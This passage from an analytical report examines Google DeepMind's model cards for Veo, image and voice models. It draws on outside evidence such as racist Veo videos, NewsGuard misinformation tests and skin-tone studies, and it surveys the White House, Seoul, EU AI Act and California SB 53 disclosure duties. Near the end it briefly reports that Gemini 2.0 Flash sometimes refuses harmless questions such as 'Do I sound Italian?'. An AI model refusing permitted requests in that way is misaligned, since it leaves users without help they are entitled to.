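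Some of these clips show a limit of Google's testing method. The company's classifier checked each Veo video together with its prompt, but it could not check a caption that a user added later on TikTok. In one clip, monkeys run around a restaurant, and the caption presents them as the usual customers of a Waffle House in Atlanta. If the user wrote the caption after generating the video, the classifier would have missed an essential part of the insult. This limit doesn't account for the police video, in which the dialogue itself is racist.

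SynthID does little against this kind of harm. As Richards notes, a hateful message doesn't have to look real to reinforce racist beliefs, and many of the clips openly mentioned AI. Racist AI videos were still spreading in December, when Axios' *Racist AI fakes are now a business — and a political tool* (2025) named Veo 3 and Sora as easy ways to make them.

Richards' article contains no response from Google.

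### False claims in images and speech

NewsGuard's tests of Nano Banana Pro and Gemini Live are more systematic, because the testers counted refusals as well as successes. *Google’s New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader* (Chomnalez and Rubinson, 2025) covers Nano Banana Pro, and *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) covers Gemini Live.

| | Nano Banana Pro | Gemini Live |
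|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 December 2025 | 19 February 2026 |
| Claims | 30 from NewsGuard's database, five on each of six subjects | 20 from the same database, five on each of four subjects |
| Prompts | One per claim, asking for a matching image | Three per claim: a neutral question, a leading question and a malicious request |
| Harmful output | 30 of 30 | 14 of 60 |
| Google's reply | Asked for the images, then gave no comment | None to two emails |

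The image test matches a card closely because NewsGuard tested Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) within two weeks of the card's publication. The testers needed only plain descriptions, such as one of a news broadcast reporting a false story. In three cases the model added convincing details of its own, such as the likeness of a real news presenter and the name of a company's chief executive. It also complied with all nine prompts that involved public figures.

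Since all 30 attempts succeeded, the true success rate for similar prompts is probably at least 90%. That rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, because NewsGuard chose claims that would work well as pictures. NewsGuard also didn't ask for pictures of true news stories, so the test can't show whether a stricter filter would block legitimate requests. *OpenAI’s Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that Sora 2 made videos for 16 of 20 false claims in a similar NewsGuard test.

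Most of the result isn't relevant to the Gemini 3 Pro Image card, because the card's list of forbidden content doesn't include misinformation. The exception is health. Google DeepMind forbids medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, yet the model drew a graph purporting to show that measles infection protects against cancer. Google could argue that a graph isn't advice, but a viewer might well act on it.

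For Gemini Live, Blachez and colleagues found that malicious requests succeeded far more often than the other kinds. They give the rate as 50% (ten of 20) in one paragraph and 45% (nine of 20) in another. Gemini Live also repeated foreign disinformation more often (six of 15 prompts) than false health claims (one of 15). ChatGPT's voice mode repeated false claims in 13 of 60 prompts, too close to Gemini's 14 to show a difference. Amazon's Alexa+ repeated none, so a voice assistant can avoid this failure. NewsGuard credits Alexa+'s access to reliable news sources, but it didn't test the assistant without them.

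The card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live came out five weeks after this audit and contains no content-safety result, so the audit doesn't contradict it. NewsGuard names the product but not the underlying model. It also judged only the words, so its findings don't show whether Gemini can imitate a voice or identify a speaker.

### Skin tone

Outside evidence supports Google DeepMind's finding that Veo 3 tends to show people with lighter skin. The most direct support comes from *VABench* (2025), a benchmark for video with sound. The paper reports that in its sample videos, Veo 3 mostly generated people with Caucasian features, while Seedance, a model from an Asian developer, mostly generated people who looked Asian. It suggests that the difference may come from the training data. It gives no counts, so it doesn't show how large the skew is.

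*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) does give numbers, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. The study used four prompts that specified nothing about the person, such as "a person, photorealistic", and ran each 400 times. Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of the 1,600 images as showing white people and none as showing Black or Asian people. It classified 93.7% as women. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 had nearly the same share of white people (96.9%) but mostly generated men.

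The software's race labels are estimates, and race isn't the same as skin tone. Balestrio also measured skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest) and which Google DeepMind used for Veo. Gemini's average for each prompt was between 4.2 and 5.1, compared with about 3.5 for OpenAI's model. So although the software classified almost everyone in the Google model's images as white, their skin wasn't uniformly pale. Makeup may explain part of this, since blush on the cheeks affects the measurement.

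These results make the company's finding about Veo 3 more believable, but they don't show how large the skew is, because Balestrio tested a different model with different prompts. Google DeepMind's prompts asked for 140 professions. The study also measures something in image generators that the cards for the later Gemini image models omit. Anyone with access to those models could repeat the study on them.

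### Examples, failure rates and scale

A single harmful video disproves a claim that a model never makes such videos, but it can't show how often the model fails, because that requires a count of all attempts. Richards collected clips because they were racist, so the collection contains no refusals. A hundred such clips could come from a filter that fails once in ten attempts or once in a million.

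NewsGuard's failure rates are based on a known number of prompts, but those prompts all request falsehoods. To estimate how often harmful output occurs in actual use, readers would also need to know how many requests users make and how many of those seek something harmful, as with OpenAI's image tests.

Google has so many users that its models can produce many harmful outputs even if harmful requests are rare and few of them succeed. The Gemini app had 400 million monthly users in May 2025, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #56* (2025). Suppose, for illustration, that each user asked for one picture a month, that one request in 1,000 was for something forbidden, and that the filters stopped 99% of those. About 4,000 forbidden pictures would get through every month.

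The number of outputs is also a poor guide to how many people see them. The user might never share most of those 4,000 pictures, while the police video that Richards found had 14.2 million views.

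## What laws and voluntary promises require of these cards

A model card can be vague or incomplete without breaking any rule. Whether it breaks one depends on which laws and promises cover image, video or audio models, what they require the developer to publish, and by when. Google has made promises to governments and in its own documents, and the European Union and California have since passed laws on advanced AI models.

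### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, Google and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, limitations, effects on risks such as bias, and adversarial testing results. The promise applied to models more powerful than the best at the time, including image generators more powerful than OpenAI's DALL-E 2. It set no benchmark for video or speech models and no deadline for the reports. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

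Google was also among the sixteen companies that made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Four more have joined since, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. Google DeepMind published the first version of its FSF in May 2024. The companies also promised to be open about how they applied their frameworks, unless openness would increase risk or reveal too much commercially sensitive information. The commitments cover general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. That definition excludes Veo, Imagen and Lyria but might include a conversational Gemini model.

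No law enforces either promise, but critics still hold Google to them. Fortune cited both in its 2025 article on the missing card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) uses the Seoul commitments as one of its indicators. The White House promise is the more useful standard for the media-generation cards because it mentions image generation and includes a commitment to report test results. The Imagen 4 card arguably falls short of that standard because it describes red teaming but gives no results.

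### What Google promises in its own documents

The FSF's publication clauses are weak. If a model reaches a CCL and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google DeepMind "aims" to share relevant information with governments. This "may" include evaluation results and plans for reducing the risk. The company may also consider telling other outside organisations. The framework contains no promise to publish a model card or test results for any model, so a card can omit frontier safety without breaking these clauses. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

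The Gemini 2.0 Flash card from April 2025 sets a more demanding standard. In it, Google DeepMind says its cards should give the most important facts about a Gemini model, including its limitations, how safely it performs and what the company has done to reduce the risks. The company also promises regular reports on dangerous capabilities.

By that description, the Gemini 3.1 Flash Live card is incomplete, because its only safety result is a verdict on frontier risks based on tests of another model. But the description states a purpose and sets no deadline, and it applies only to Gemini models, not to Veo, Imagen or Lyria.

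### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever the companies are based. The Act defines such a model by its generality and its ability to do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a rough test with two conditions:

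- The developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) to train the model.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission includes image and video generators because they can produce a wide range of visual material, although it considers them less versatile than language models. A model that passes the test can still be exempt if it does only a narrow set of tasks. Examples in the guidelines include models trained specifically to transcribe speech, read text aloud, or make music from prompts and lyrics. Lyria 3 is therefore probably exempt. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

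It is less clear whether Gemini's transcription and text-to-speech models are exempt. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. If Google developed Gemini 3.5 Transcribe from Gemini 3 Pro's pre-training run, Google would have the same legal duties for both, even though the transcriber performs a narrow task. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live is more clearly covered because it holds open-ended conversations and the Commission counts speech as language.

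Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks to the EU from the most advanced models. The EU presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model adversarially, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this group.

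A voluntary Code of Practice, which Google signed in 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign it agree to send the EU's AI Office a safety report on each model with systemic risk. They agree to publish a summary only as far as necessary to assess or reduce those risks, so the Code doesn't guarantee readers a full safety report, even for the most advanced models.

These rules have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the EU market by then, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

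The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The best-known change delays the rules for "high-risk" systems, in many cases until December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). That delay doesn't help Google here, because the AI Office's full powers of investigation and enforcement still began on 2 August, as FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, told its members.

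A separate part of the Act requires companies to mark AI-generated content, regardless of how much compute was used in training. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that this duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and to older ones since 2 December. SynthID watermarks may help Google comply, but the duty applies to the images, videos and audio and doesn't require a model card.

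### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, as the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) notes. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. That total includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks.

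A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must list the model's languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A model card that contains all this satisfies the law.

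SB 53 leaves much of the meaning of "substantially modified" to developers. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide when a change is big enough to require a new report. In Google's framework, a change counts only if Google believes it could undermine the company's reasons for accepting the model's risks. Google therefore largely decides for itself whether a voice version of a frontier model needs a new report.

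The required summaries also cover only "catastrophic risks", meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes or cyber attacks committed by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. Sexual deepfakes, racist videos and voice fraud directed by a person don't qualify, so a card could comply with SB 53 without reporting any results on forbidden content.

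The law prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and this applies to the frontier statements in cards for covered models. A developer has a defence if it acted reasonably and in good faith.

Another California law fits media generators better. According to the summary of existing law in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), developers must post documentation about the training data of generative AI systems available to Californians. They have had to do this since January 2026, and must do it again before each new release or substantial modification. The summary includes no compute threshold. The brief descriptions of training data in Google's cards may not be enough, but Google could also post the documentation elsewhere.

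The rules may soon change. By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must advise whether to update the definition of a frontier model, considering, among other things, whether outsiders can verify which models the law covers. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the state's governor also ordered recommendations on mandatory independent verification, due in November 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

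### Veo 3.1 Lite under each set of rules

To apply the thresholds, a reader needs to know how much computing went into training. The Commission gives a formula for estimating this:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

*C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* each chip's maximum operations per second, and *U* the share of that maximum actually used.

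Suppose a company trains a model on 1,000 chips, each capable of 5 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and uses 40% of their capacity. Together the chips perform 2 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second. Training would reach 10²³ operations after about six days, 10²⁵ after 19 months and 10²⁶ after 16 years. With 20,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁵ after about 29 days and 10²⁶ after about 290.

Google doesn't disclose how many chips it used to train Veo 3.1 Lite or how long the training took. The model very likely exceeded the lowest compute threshold, since the Commission estimates that training an image generator with only one billion parameters took about 10²³ operations. It is harder to tell whether the model exceeded the higher thresholds.

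| Source of duty | Does it cover Veo 3.1 Lite? | What must Google publish? | By when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | Arguable, because it is a cheaper version of an existing model | A report that includes results of adversarial tests | No deadline |
| Seoul commitments | No, because it isn't general-purpose | Nothing | – |
| FSF | Probably not a frontier model | Nothing | – |
| EU, general-purpose models | Probably, but the **training compute is undisclosed** | A summary of the training content | At release or by August 2027 |
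| EU, systemic risk | **Unknown: training compute undisclosed** | Possibly a summary of the safety report, under the Code | As above |
| EU, marking of AI content | Yes | Nothing, but Google must mark the videos | By 2 December 2026 |
| SB 53 | Probably not general enough; **training compute undisclosed** | A transparency report, if the law applies | At release |
| California, training data | Yes, if Californians can use it | Documentation of the training data | Before release |

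The EU deadline for Veo 3.1 Lite depends on how Google made it. If Google trained it from scratch, the duties applied when it came out in 2026. If Google developed it from Veo 3 and had already offered Veo 3 in the EU before August 2025, the Commission would treat the two as one older model, and Google would have until August 2027 to comply.

It is unclear whether SB 53 applies to Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, mainly because of its parent model, Gemini 3 Pro. If training Gemini 3 Pro took more than 10²⁶ operations and Google fine-tuned the voice model from it, SB 53 would count all that computing towards Flash Live too. If Google trained a smaller model on Gemini 3 Pro's outputs, that computing might not count. The card came out on launch day, so it met the law's deadline if the law applied. But SB 53 requires a report "containing" the listed information, and it is unclear whether a link to the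 parent's card is enough.

### Documents for regulators and documents for the public

Developers owe several of the most informative documents to regulators or business customers, so a short public card doesn't prove that regulators know equally little. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the text of SB 53 give these recipients:

| Document | Who receives it? |
|---|---|
| EU summary of training content | The public |
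| EU technical documentation on training, testing, computing and energy use | The AI Office, on request |
| EU documentation for companies that build on the model | Those companies |
| EU reports of serious incidents | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California transparency report | The public |
| California summaries of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
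| California reports of critical safety incidents | The Office of Emergency Services |

The AI Office can therefore ask how much computing power Google used to train Veo, but the public can't work out whether the rules apply. The public also can't get California's incident reports through a records request. The state will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2027.

In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the general approach behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their models, so the state trusts them to choose and describe their safety measures, and government bodies check those claims. They argue that California still needs a stronger system for assessing models. Until it has one, readers mostly have to trust the developer.

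### What the transparency ratings measure

Outside ratings offer another standard, but they say little about Google's media-generation or audio cards. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41. Google's score dropped by six points and put it in a middle group with an average of 36. (Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores.)

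The index rates companies on their flagship models, so Google's score doesn't apply to Veo, Imagen or Gemini's voice models. The index includes one company best known for image generation, Midjourney, but it scored 14 and tied with xAI for last place, which makes it a low standard for judging Google's image cards.

Two of the general findings are still useful. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least, so the gap for Veo 3.1 Lite is common in the industry. Companies also tended to publish evaluation results without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, but most of Google's media-generation cards contain no content-safety results at all.

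In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, gave Google DeepMind a C overall and a B− for information sharing. Seven outside experts set the grades. Readers shouldn't treat the B− as a grade for the model cards, because it covers subjects such as incident reporting and lobbying as well as technical disclosure, and the institute assessed testing only for flagship models. The institute considered generated media mainly through an indicator for watermarking, where it praised Google DeepMind's "strong watermark protection".

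### The argument over short cards

One argument for short cards is that a full report on every version of a model would repeat a lot of text. Veo 3.1 Lite, for example, is a cheaper version of a model that Google had already tested. Both laws partly allow for this. The EU treats versions from the same training run as one model, and California requires a new report only after a substantial modification. Short cards are also easier to read, which is why Mitchell and colleagues wanted them to be one or two pages.

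Another reason is that several products may share the same filters and monitoring, in which case it makes sense to describe them once. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) describes launch reviews for both models and applications, and continuous monitoring by automated systems and human reviewers.

Google also has reasons to keep its test prompts secret. It already withholds its assurance prompts from its own developers so the results stay meaningful, and published prompts could give abusers a list of attacks to try.

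Critics reply that outsiders can't check a claim without numbers. Moses points out that developers write most of the disclosures that California requires, and he wants the state to force them to accept more independent evaluators. References between cards make checking even harder, because a chain of links can end without a published baseline, as it does for Veo 3.1 Lite.

The critics have the better argument that the cards should include results, but not that they should be longer. A table with the number of prompts, the violation rate and the rate of unnecessary refusals would take a few lines. OpenAI published failure rates for nine types of forbidden image without publishing its prompts. A breakdown like OpenAI's might show abusers which filter is weakest, but Google could publish an overall rate instead, or wait until it had fixed the worst problems.

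A short card can also be specific. In the Gemini 2.0 Flash card, Google DeepMind admits that the model sometimes refuses harmless questions, such as "Do I sound Italian?" That example is more useful to a developer of a voice product than a list of evaluation types.

SB 53 offers a sensible model for cases where secrecy is justified. A developer may remove information from a required document to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Google could do the same in cards that the law doesn't cover, so that readers can tell whether it withheld a result or never ran the test.
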